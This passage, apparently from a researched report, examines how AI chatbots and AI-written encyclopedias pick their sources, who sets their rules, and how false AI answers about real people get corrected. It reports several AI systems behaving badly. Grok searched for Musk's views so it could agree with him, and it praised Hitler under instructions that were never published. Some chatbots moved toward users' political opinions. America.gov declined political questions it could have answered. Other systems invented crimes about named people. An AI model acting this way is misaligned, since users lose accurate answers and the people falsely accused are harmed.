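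Musk built Grokipedia because he rejected Wikipedia's judgement, so grading it by Wikipedia's ratings is a little circular. But Triedman and Mantzarlis also used quality scores from outside researchers, and Grokipedia's sources did worse on those too. According to Adair, later research found that Grokipedia's articles sometimes skew to the right.

Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, found two Grokipedia articles about himself, both labelled "fact-checked by Grok". One mixed his career with that of a baseball player of the same name, who died in 2002, and credited him with 19 years in the minor leagues. The other, which was only about him, had 32 errors in 5,600 words. Wikipedia's article on him had 700 words and no errors. Only seven of the 32 errors seemed to be pure inventions, such as an award from Manhattan College, so a model that invented nothing could still have made the other 25.

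Adair checked only his own biography, which is a tiny sample, although few people could check it better. But he also thinks Grok is good at finding details on obscure websites and can add context and balance that Wikipedia's overworked editors miss. Wikipedia's article about him dwelt on trivial events in his career, passed over bigger ones and included no criticism of his work. The main advantage of Grokipedia's approach is that a program can research people whom no volunteer cares about, and it doesn't depend on editors who may leave after losing an argument, as those in Steinsson's study did.

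Readers who object to a Grokipedia article can't edit it. They can propose a change, which Grok then reviews, so the same model writes the article, checks it and decides whether to accept changes to it. The site shows the requests and whether Grok approved them, but Adair points out that Wikipedia reveals more about its editors and every change they make.

Renée DiResta and Ronald Robertson reported in Lawfare that Grokipedia stopped reviewing edits in April 2026 without telling anyone. Updates resumed in late September, so someone who asked for a correction in April could have waited about five months, roughly as long as the false accusation stayed in John Seigenthaler's Wikipedia biography. Mistakes that Grokipedia copied from Wikipedia could also have stayed up after Wikipedia's editors fixed the originals.

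These mistakes can reach people who never visit Grokipedia. In January 2026 The Verge reported that Ahrefs, a marketing software company, had analysed 13.6 million ChatGPT prompts. Grokipedia appeared in about 263,000 of the answers (2%) and English Wikipedia in 2.9 million (21%). The same month, The Guardian found that GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times across more than a dozen questions, including some about Iranian organisations and the British historian Richard Evans. The model did not cite Grokipedia when asked directly about several well-known false claims. This fits the pattern of data voids, since an AI-written page competes with fewer other sources on obscure subjects.

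When ChatGPT cites Grokipedia, one language model is repeating text that another generated and may have taken from Wikipedia. A user who sees the citation may wrongly think that a second source has confirmed the answer.

### NewsGuard AI

NewsGuard, the company that tested chatbots with partisan and foreign propaganda, launched its own chatbot in June 2026. According to NewsGuard (2026), its staff had rated more than 36,000 news sources since 2018, and the chatbot uses only the roughly 12,000 they consider generally reliable. Each rating is a score out of 100, based on nine criteria.

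| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
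| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

A site gets all the points for a criterion or none. A site that failed only the first would still score 78, but one that repeatedly publishes falsehoods is likely to fail the second as well and score 60. The last four criteria are mostly about provenance, and the Kalamazoo Beacon, which hid who ran it, would probably have failed several of them. The chatbot ignores any site that NewsGuard's staff have not approved, so it would not need to recognise the Beacon as partisan. It also consults NewsGuard's catalogue of 64,000 false claims.

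This protects users from planted websites, but it also shuts out a new local site with a true story until somebody rates the site. A good score also doesn't guarantee that a particular article is right. Many reputable newspapers accurately reported the WHO's early denial of airborne spread, for example, and a chatbot limited to those papers could easily have repeated it. NewsGuard's staff make mistakes too. In 2021 the company apologised for misdescribing what some websites had published about a possible laboratory leak. In some cases it had lumped the leak theory together with the claim that the virus was man-made, a confusion that Facebook's ban also encouraged.

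A subscription costs $6 a month, and NewsGuard promises to share revenue equally with the publishers that its chatbot cites. Some partner publishers also receive half of the revenue from subscribers they refer. Payment may persuade publishers that block AI crawlers to take part. The fact-checking site Snopes, for example, blocks most chatbots but agreed to become a partner. Other early partners include *The Atlantic* and the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

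The arrangement gives NewsGuard a new conflict of interest. If its staff gave a partner a failing score, the partner would lose its income from citations and might stop sending subscribers to NewsGuard. There is no evidence that this has affected a rating. But NewsGuard asks publishers to disclose such conflicts as part of its criteria, and readers should expect the same of the company.

### The dispute over NewsGuard's ratings

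Conservatives have accused NewsGuard of bias for years. The Media Research Center has reported that left-leaning outlets get much higher average scores than right-leaning ones. As with Wikipedia's list, the gap could come from biased ratings or from a real difference in accuracy. In 2023, Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of news-site ratings, including NewsGuard's, and found that they largely agreed. This makes it less likely that NewsGuard's staff simply followed their own politics, though the different raters could share a bias.

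NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that it has scored Fox News above the liberal channel MSNBC. NewsGuard also has critics on the left. *Consortium News*, which often attacks American foreign policy, sued in 2023 over NewsGuard's warning label and its work for the Pentagon, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2025.

The US government has since taken up the conservative complaint. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, soon to become chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel" and asked Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company about their dealings with it. NewsGuard sells its ratings to advertisers, who use them to avoid unreliable sites. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, demanded internal documents from the company as part of an inquiry into advertising boycotts.

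The FTC then set conditions on a merger between two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic. These include limits on steering adverts away from publishers on the basis of outside ratings of their journalistic standards. NewsGuard says this wording targets its business. In February 2026 it sued the FTC, arguing that its ratings are journalism and that the government was punishing it for opinions protected by the First Amendment.

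A competition regulator can legitimately ask whether advertisers agreed among themselves to boycott a publisher. But an agency that can cut off a rating company's customers can also influence its ratings. NewsGuard could easily reduce the pressure by raising the scores of outlets that the government likes, and any outlet whose score rose above the chatbot's cutoff would become one of its sources. The chatbot's users could not easily tell whether the outlet had improved or NewsGuard had given in to the pressure.

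### America.gov

President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. The General Services Administration runs the site, and a White House team called the National Design Studio built it, according to Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*. It uses Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok, the model that also writes Grokipedia. According to the site, every answer comes from official government websites and links to the originals, which is a much stricter rule about sources than Grokipedia's. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, puts the number of official sources at more than 29,000.

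The rule suits questions about passports or Social Security, because an agency is the best source for its own fees and deadlines. It also keeps out commercial sites that imitate government ones. But official sources sometimes disagree with each other or with the president, and several of the chatbot's first answers contradicted Trump.

ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) reports that the America.gov chatbot told Associated Press reporters that official sources did not show fraud on a scale that changed the 2020 election. It also told them that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice and that Trump had already won twice. Legum's *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026) describes the chatbot rejecting Trump's claim that tens of thousands of farms and ranches had gone bankrupt under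 Joe Biden. The chatbot cited 139 farm bankruptcies in 2023, and it used official price data to show that groceries had not become much cheaper since Trump returned to office.

The refusals started while Trump was still speaking at the launch. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, and other reporters found that the answers went back and forth for two days. Early accounts had suggested a single change overnight.

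| Time | Question | Response | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, during the launch | The 2020 election, Trump's impeachments and his felony convictions | Refused as "political questions" | ABC News |
| 29 September, afternoon | Whether grocery prices had fallen | Refused | Legum |
| 29 September, evening | Similar questions | Answered | Legum |
| 30 September, about 9:15 a.m. | Who won in 2020 | Refused | Lotz |
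| 30 September, morning, in Arkansas | Who won in 2020 | Answered: Biden | Lotz |
| 30 September, by late afternoon | Who won in 2020 | Answered: Biden | Lotz |

Reporters also got different responses when they asked the chatbot about inflation on 30 September. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) reports that CNN's Daniel Dale found it would no longer say whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history. The news agency AFP asked a similar question that day and got a clear "No", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

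Nobody outside the project knows why this happened. Someone may have changed the chatbot's hidden instructions. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that there could also be innocent causes. If a question is close to what a model treats as too political, the model might answer it one time and decline it another. Gemini and Grok may also have different thresholds. The site stores some answers for up to two hours, so one person could get an old answer while another asking at the same moment gets a new one.

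Nesting's explanations fit the mixed answers on the second morning fairly well. They are less convincing for the launch, when refusals appeared within hours across several subjects that embarrassed the president. New instructions would explain those refusals more simply, but then either someone must have relaxed the instructions by the evening or they worked only part of the time. The GSA did not immediately answer questions about the chatbot's limits, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site.

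Whatever the cause, the refusals did not follow from the rule about sources, since certified election results and grocery prices are both official information. An operator that limits which documents a chatbot may read can also limit which questions it may answer.

### Health answers from official sources

On the day of the launch, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a conference that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked the site 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. She found that it got some things right and others wrong, and pointed out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC.

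America.gov therefore gives patients little independent help in checking what those agencies recommend. The American Academy of Pediatrics' website, for example, is not an official source. Government sites do hold some outside research, including the summaries in PubMed, a database of medical papers, but PubMed also belongs to a health department agency. If the chatbot gives the CDC's page more weight than those papers, its answer will reflect Kennedy's change to the page.

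Official pages can also be out of date. Legum reports that the chatbot corrected Trump's claim that the United States required 72 childhood injections, noting that the CDC offers guidance but does not require them. It added that CDC materials had described protecting children from 14 diseases before age two. But the schedule had changed more than once that year, and a parent could easily take the figure as current.

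Trump can replace the officials responsible for the statistics that embarrassed him. In August 2025 he fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the grocery figures, after a poor jobs report. There is no sign that anyone has since falsified the bureau's price data. If someone did, America.gov would have no outside source to check the figures against, whereas a general chatbot could look for private price surveys.

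### Changing the rules without notice

Wikipedia's editors have to change a source's rating in public. None of these three systems gives its users the same protection.

xAI can change which sources Grok favours by retraining the model or rewriting its instructions, and a reader would see only the new article. NewsGuard is more open, since it publishes its criteria and asks publishers for comment before it fails them. Users can look up an outlet's score and see why it lost points. But the score doesn't explain how the chatbot chooses between two approved publishers that disagree. The company says it trained the chatbot with 41 "editorial safeguards", and a change to one of those could alter thousands of answers while every score stayed the same.

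An agency can change America.gov's answers by rewriting one of its own pages, and the GSA or the White House can change them by altering the chatbot's instructions. Rewriting a page usually leaves some evidence because outside archives keep old copies, much as foreign libraries kept the Beria pages. Outsiders would have to infer a change in the instructions from the chatbot's answers. When Axios asked the chatbot about its instructions, it replied that it could not share them. The public learned about the refusals because reporters had kept screenshots and asked the same questions again.

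*America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump's order gives the White House budget office 90 days to tell agencies how to connect their larger online services to the site. From early 2027, people should be able to use it to enrol in Medicare or apply for a passport. People can easily find the 2020 election result elsewhere if the site won't give it, but someone who gets a wrong answer about whether they qualify for Medicare may never apply, and may not keep a screenshot to show what the site told them.

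## Who sets the rules for general-purpose chatbots

Reporters had to work out America.gov's limits by asking it questions. The companies behind the main general-purpose chatbots publish at least some of their rules on facts, experts and politics, so outsiders can check the chatbots' answers against them. But each company wrote its own rules and can change them at any time.

### What the developers have written down

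OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its rules the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources, "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support". The company did not list those sources or give official bodies special status. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should normally describe the laws and the range of views without taking a stance.

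In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to give each significant view on a topic attention in proportion to its "acceptance and evidential support". This is close to Wikipedia's due weight rule, but a view's acceptance may not match the evidence for it. In March 2020 most health bodies accepted the WHO's view that COVID-19 was not airborne, although the evidence for it was weak. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a later version of the Model Spec than the one quoted here, from August 2026, clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

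*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out Anthropic's rules for the chatbot Claude. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence in a claim to follow the evidence, even where a government agency or an official scientific body disagrees. Claude may disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and Anthropic considers it dishonest to give a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy. On contested political questions, Claude should normally give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself. Anthropic advises this caution because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

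Google's guidelines for its Gemini app rely more on consensus. They treat medical information that conflicts with established scientific or medical consensus as a harmful inaccuracy. On political questions that facts or expert consensus can't settle, Gemini should present several points of view.

xAI has published instructions that Grok receives with each conversation, known as a system prompt. A July 2025 version told Grok to look for sources representing all parties to a controversy and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media and X users were biased. Grok could make "politically incorrect" claims if empirical evidence supported them, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*.

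None of these rules mentions the CDC's page on vaccines and autism, but each suggests how a chatbot should treat it.

| Developer | Closest written rule | Likely result for the CDC's autism page |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Emphasise the strongest scientific support | No link found, with less attention to the CDC's position |
| Anthropic | Follow the evidence, even against official bodies | No link found, and the CDC's position goes beyond the evidence |
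| Google | Avoid conflict with established medical consensus | No link found, if the consensus includes experts outside the CDC |
| xAI | Find sources for all parties and assume subjective views are biased | Depends on how Grok weighs the parties |

The rules would have differed more in March 2020. Google's could have kept a chatbot close to the view that COVID-19 was not airborne, while Anthropic's would have let it say the question was unsettled. Anthropic's rule has the opposite risk, because a model that wrongly thinks it has good reason to disagree could promote a treatment that doesn't work, as some people did with hydroxychloroquine.

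The more detailed rules about sources may not be public. Anthropic says it may give Claude separate guidelines on topics such as weighing search results of varying reliability, and that it may use some guidelines in training without publishing them widely. Outsiders may therefore know that Claude is allowed to contradict an official body, but not which websites it should trust more than that body's own.

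### Written rules and measured behaviour

A chatbot might not follow its developer's rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements of how models should behave and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

OpenAI has a rule against taking a stance on moral questions, but in Timoneda's experiment, GPT-5.5 usually took a position on abortion and moved towards the user's view. The Model Spec lets users ask for a particular viewpoint, but these users had not asked for one. Claude declined to take a position far more often, as Anthropic's rules would suggest, but no published rule explains why it declined less often with strong conservatives.

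All six systems went along with the user's opinion on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda takes this as evidence that the systems that declined on politics were following a policy rather than lacking the ability to answer. Such policies can also vary by language. Timoneda cites a study by Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English.

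The companies' own tests can miss this kind of behaviour. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias, but that share covers all conversations, most of which aren't about politics. Its test uses about 500 prompts, with five differently slanted versions for each of about 100 topics. Anthropic asks a model to argue opposite sides of the same issue and compares the results. On that test Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, slightly above Anthropic's models. Both tests use single questions, so they can't detect a system that adjusts to what a user revealed earlier in the conversation, as Grok 4.3 later did for conservatives on abortion.

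### How xAI changed Grok's answers in 2025

In February 2025, X users found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". It excluded sources on one side of a question, though it didn't direct Grok to state anything false. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone and that the company reversed the change once people pointed it out. People could catch the change because xAI had made the prompt visible to users.

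In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change by an employee. It then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and promised to keep them up to date.

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim that several studies support. Grok's instructions changed again in early July, this time officially, when xAI told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted that year.

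*The New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok under different xAI system prompts to test how much the instructions mattered. When asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the May prompt said it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The June answer had compared how deadly the violence was, while the July one counted incidents, so the choice of measure could change the impression even if both figures were accurate. Nothing suggests that new research appeared between the two prompts, and a reversal without new evidence was also one of the signs of capture at the CDC.

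By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A few sentences of instructions from xAI could therefore shift many answers, though not always in the direction its owner wanted. A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

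The prompts xAI published didn't show everything that affected Grok. On 8 July the chatbot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed instructions that included "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison (2026), a programmer who follows changes to chatbots' instructions, points out that this wording was not in the published prompts.

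Grok 4, released the same week, sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Its published prompt didn't tell it to do this, and outsiders found the behaviour by watching what Grok searched for. The model had apparently reasoned that it should agree with the company that made it. xAI then added a line to the published prompt requiring "independent analysis" that did not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

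Even a complete system prompt is useful only while it is current. xAI had promised regular updates, but SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, which tracks the company's public collection of prompts, lists the last change as six months old. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their main chatbots, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and three Chinese developers did not. Anthropic's published version left out the descriptions of Claude's tools.

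Regulators may see more than the public does. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models asks developers to report a model's system prompt, the principles it should follow, how it should rank them and which topics it should refuse. The report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, so it could help officials investigate a change like the one in July 2025, but users would still have to discover such a change themselves.

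### When governments set the rule

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok praised Hitler, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies to language models that federal agencies buy and sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to indicate uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A supplier that loses a contract for breaking these terms may have to pay for removing the system.

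The first principle resembles the developers' own rules. The second is harder to apply neutrally, because the order's examples of "ideological dogmas", chiefly diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, come from one side of American politics. Both principles could also conflict with what an agency wants. If Kennedy's health department bought a truth-seeking model, for example, the model would have to contradict the CDC's autism page, and the department would help decide whether the supplier had kept to its contract.

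The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must ask suppliers for documents describing the model and its acceptable uses, and for a way to report bad answers. The guidance doesn't set a minimum score for accuracy or neutrality, which limits the government's power to dictate particular answers but also makes it hard to show that a model has failed.

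It is hard to find any effect of the order on chatbots' answers so far. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of political bias in the months after it, but both had worked on the problem earlier. The order also did not keep Grok out of government. In September 2025, before the guidance existed, the General Services Administration agreed to offer Grok to agencies for 42 cents each, and a year later it became one of the two models behind America.gov.

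China's rules cover chatbots offered to the public, not just those the government buys. Since August 2023, providers have had to uphold "core socialist values", avoid content that could undermine the state and take steps to make answers accurate. A technical standard from 2024, which a similar national standard replaced in November 2025, turned this into tests:

- Developers may not collect training text from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, which includes prohibited political content.
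- A model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions.
- It must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it is supposed to answer. That second set has to include questions about China's political system and history.

The last requirement prevents a developer from passing by refusing to discuss politics at all, because the model has to discuss the political system in acceptable terms. These rules are much clearer than the American ones, and an outsider can see who made them. But a clear rule can still require a chatbot to give false answers or avoid a subject. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, declines to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Excluding sources from training also removes the evidence a model would need to detect errors in an official account.

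### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit group, tried letting the public write a chatbot's rules. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the population by age, sex, income and region, used an online platform called Polis, where they could propose rules or vote on other people's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 34 votes each.

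Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns and looked for statements that both groups supported. A statement's score is roughly the share agreeing in one group multiplied by the share agreeing in the other. If 90% of one group and 40% of the other support a rule, it scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A rule with 65% support in each group has the same average support but scores about 0.42. Like Community Notes, this method favours agreement between people who usually disagree.

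Anthropic's staff merged similar statements and rewrote them for use in training. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in the company's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one small model on the public's version and another on its own rules. The models performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

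The model remained an experiment. Anthropic added only one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, when it released Claude 3 in March 2024. The experiment showed that a company could train a working model on the public's rules, but the participants had no power to make Anthropic use them.

OpenAI asked people about rules it had already written, which it calls the Model Spec. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some changes in early 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In a larger exercise published that August, more than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI reported that their choices mostly agreed with the Model Spec. It turned the disagreements into proposed edits, adopted some and postponed or rejected others. The September 2025 update was mainly about AI agents, but OpenAI's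 notes also mention "several other improvements based on public input".

Ranking answers is easier than drafting rules, and it can reveal preferences that people would struggle to put into words. But under this method OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the disagreements and decided what to change. In their experiments, both companies treated the public's input as advice and made the final decisions themselves.

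### Four claims to the right to decide

A developer could argue that its rules are legitimate because they produce accurate answers. For a parent asking about vaccines, accuracy matters more than who wrote the rule. But everyone who wants to set the rules claims to serve the truth. Musk calls Grok "maximally truth-seeking", Trump's order requires truth-seeking, and OpenAI's section on objectivity is titled "Seek the truth together". Track records can help decide between them when a question later gets a clear answer, as with Goldman's eclipses. But on many disputed questions, a developer that defends its rules by their accuracy is judging its own results.

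A fair procedure would avoid relying on the developer's word by requiring the company to publish its rules, announce changes, give reasons and let someone independent hear objections. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* argues that AI companies act as all three branches of government, writing rules, enforcing them and judging disputes. A company could follow a fair procedure and still enforce a bad rule, such as Facebook's ban on saying that COVID-19 was man-made. The main value of a fair procedure is that it makes mistakes easier to find. Users spotted the February change to Grok because they could read the prompt, but the instructions that xAI blamed in July were missing from its published prompts.

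A more obvious limit of public consent is that facts should not be put to a vote. If most Americans came to believe that vaccines cause autism, the Danish study would still show no link. Supporters can reply that participants in these experiments voted on how a chatbot should behave, not on what is true. That distinction is useful, but a popular rule that a chatbot should always reflect all sides would still change its answer on vaccines. Consent is a better basis for deciding whether a chatbot should volunteer an opinion on abortion, since no study can answer that. Even then, 1,000 volunteers can't consent on behalf of more than a billion users, most of whom live in other countries.

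Competition gives chatbot users alternatives that a citizen dealing with a single government website doesn't have, and companies can also say that anyone who dislikes a chatbot's rules is free to use another. But competition is a poor check on accuracy, because users have to notice a problem before they can leave. A climate sceptic who gets a sympathetic answer from Grok has no reason to switch, and may prefer Grok because of it. Switching also doesn't help those whom the chatbot misrepresents to others, for example a candidate or a newspaper.

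Evidence should determine what a chatbot states as fact, even when a government or most of its users disagree. The public has a much stronger claim to decide how the chatbot handles questions of value, such as when it should keep its opinions to itself. Developers should keep a public record of changes to both kinds of rule. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether an answer changed because of new evidence or because someone edited the instructions. No major developer yet publishes a complete record of changes to its rules on weighing sources.

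## Correcting a false AI answer and deciding who is responsible

A public record of rule changes would help explain why an answer changed, but it would not correct a false answer about a particular person. James Keene, an American author, once befriended a suspected serial killer in prison on behalf of the FBI. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 Google described him as serving life without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and later as having murdered three women. Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. The description fits the suspected killer much better, so Google's software may have confused the two men.

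### Six possible repairs

The table shows what each repair could do about a claim like the one about Keene. The times are rough estimates because developers rarely publish them.

| Repair | How fast it works | How far it reaches | How the error can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the source page | Minutes for the page, days or weeks for systems holding an old copy | Every system that reads the page again | From copies of the page or from a model's weights |
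| Remove the page from the retrieval index | Hours or days | One company's search results | From another page with the same claim |
| Block a name or phrase | Minutes or hours | Products that use the filter | Through a new wording or an unfiltered product |
| Add an instruction | Hours | Conversations that include the instruction | If the model ignores it or the developer rewrites it |
| Edit the model's weights | Minutes in research models, longer with safety tests | Products that use the edited model | Through related questions or the next model |
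| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | Products that switch to the new model | If the new model learns or invents the same claim |

Correcting the source page works best when the page is wrong, because one edit can fix the answers of several chatbots. But after editors removed the accusation against John Seigenthaler from his Wikipedia biography, it stayed on sites that had copied the page. Editing Wikipedia could not help Keene if he is right that the article never called him a murderer.

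Removing a page from the index makes more sense when the whole site is unreliable. Google's action against the network of imitation local newspapers may be why Gemini cited none of them in NPR's test. In Keene's case, removing the page would hide an accurate biography.

An AI company can quickly stop false claims about a person by blocking the person's name, but this also suppresses the true story and affects everyone who shares the name. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had generated a false claim that he went to prison for bribery. He had in fact helped to expose the bribery. By late 2024 users had noticed that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write his name. It did the same with "David Mayer", which OpenAI said a tool had flagged by mistake.

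In 2024, the privacy group noyb announced a complaint about the same problem, which it lists as *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. A public figure had asked OpenAI to correct a wrong date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block information about him but could not correct only the date.

An instruction can be more precise, because it can correct a confusion without hiding the business concerned. In February 2026 two German publishers complained that Google's AI Overviews linked them to subscription scams by unrelated companies. Later overviews warned users not to confuse the publishers' shop with the dubious company, according to the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026). Google attributed the new text to machine learning, so it is unclear whether anyone wrote an instruction.

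Researchers can also change a single fact in a model's weights. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to reworded questions, but not reliably to questions that asked for the same fact in reverse. Roi Cohen and colleagues reported in 2023 that such edits often failed to change related facts, and that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. An edited model might therefore say that Keene is free but still name him when asked which man in his story is serving life. No major developer is known to handle individual complaints this way.

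A developer can leave a false page out of the training text when retraining a model, but the error may not have come from such a page. Better search can hide an error that remains in the model's weights. ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, that he had murdered two of his children. When the privacy group noyb complained on his behalf in 2025, it acknowledged that ChatGPT had stopped repeating the claim after ChatGPT began searching the web for information about people, but argued that the false claim might still be in the model.

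### Errors that only some people see

Someone who finds a mistake on Wikipedia can send other people to the same page and its edit history. But a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so Keene might get an accurate reply when he asks about himself, while a neighbour reads that Keene is a murderer.

Suppose 2% of answers about Keene contain the accusation and each answer is independent. The chance that he sees no false answer in 50 attempts is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. He would need 149 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. If 100,000 other people each asked once, about 2,000 would still read the accusation.

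The wording of the false claim can also change after a complaint. Bot Mutiny lists later answers that Keene disputes, including two that a filter for "life sentence" would have missed. One from July 2026 called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and one from September called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin".

The people affected usually have to rely on screenshots as evidence. The German publishers used overviews attached to emails, along with a printout of a full results page, which the judges accepted. Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist who is suing Google for defamation, relies partly on the chatbot itself, which told him that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objects that he can't accuse the chatbot of making false statements and then trust this figure. The company's own records would be much better evidence, but outsiders can rarely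 see them without a court's help.

### Disclaimers, notice and fault

Courts have disagreed about whether a warning that AI makes mistakes protects the company. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. The journalist knew ChatGPT made things up, and he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. OpenAI told users in its terms to check ChatGPT's output and not to rely on it as their only source of facts, according to AEI, an American think tank.

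A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes the court's three independent reasons. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not proved that OpenAI was at fault, and he had not shown any damage. The judge also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent simply for releasing a product it knew could make mistakes. That rule would make a developer liable for every false answer, however careful the developer had been.

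In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), the law professor Eric Goldman points out that judging OpenAI's care by industry practice is a weak test, because the company is so large that it effectively sets its own standard. The case is also a poor guide to what happens when readers believe a false answer, since this journalist did not believe ChatGPT's.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says it lost customers because Google's AI wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. Its case could test negligence better than Walters's did, because the company claims actual losses and, as a private business, may not have to meet the stricter standard for public figures. Reason's *Large Libel Models* reports that a federal court sent a business's AI libel suit against Google back to Minnesota's state courts after Google missed a deadline.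 The court did not rule on whether Google was liable.

Starbuck's cases depend more on whether the company knew about the error. He first sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A Meta executive apologised publicly and admitted that an earlier fix hadn't solved the underlying problem. Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025, and he agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. He dropped the suit, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A private settlement may help the person who sued, but it doesn't create a procedure that others can use.

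Starbuck's suit against Google covers 22 statements from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. Google says that he misused its tools to produce them and that he has not named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). In July 2026, Adams, a Delaware judge, refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

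Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice, meaning that the people responsible knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. He says Google's legal department received two letters from him before any of the 22 statements appeared. Judge Adams accepted that ignoring such letters could be evidence of malice. She left Google's disclaimers for later because nobody had yet established which warnings users saw. But at this stage Starbuck only had to show that he could possibly win. Adams also allowed that the chatbot might have correctly described a bias Google built into it, although chatbots often invent explanations of how they work.

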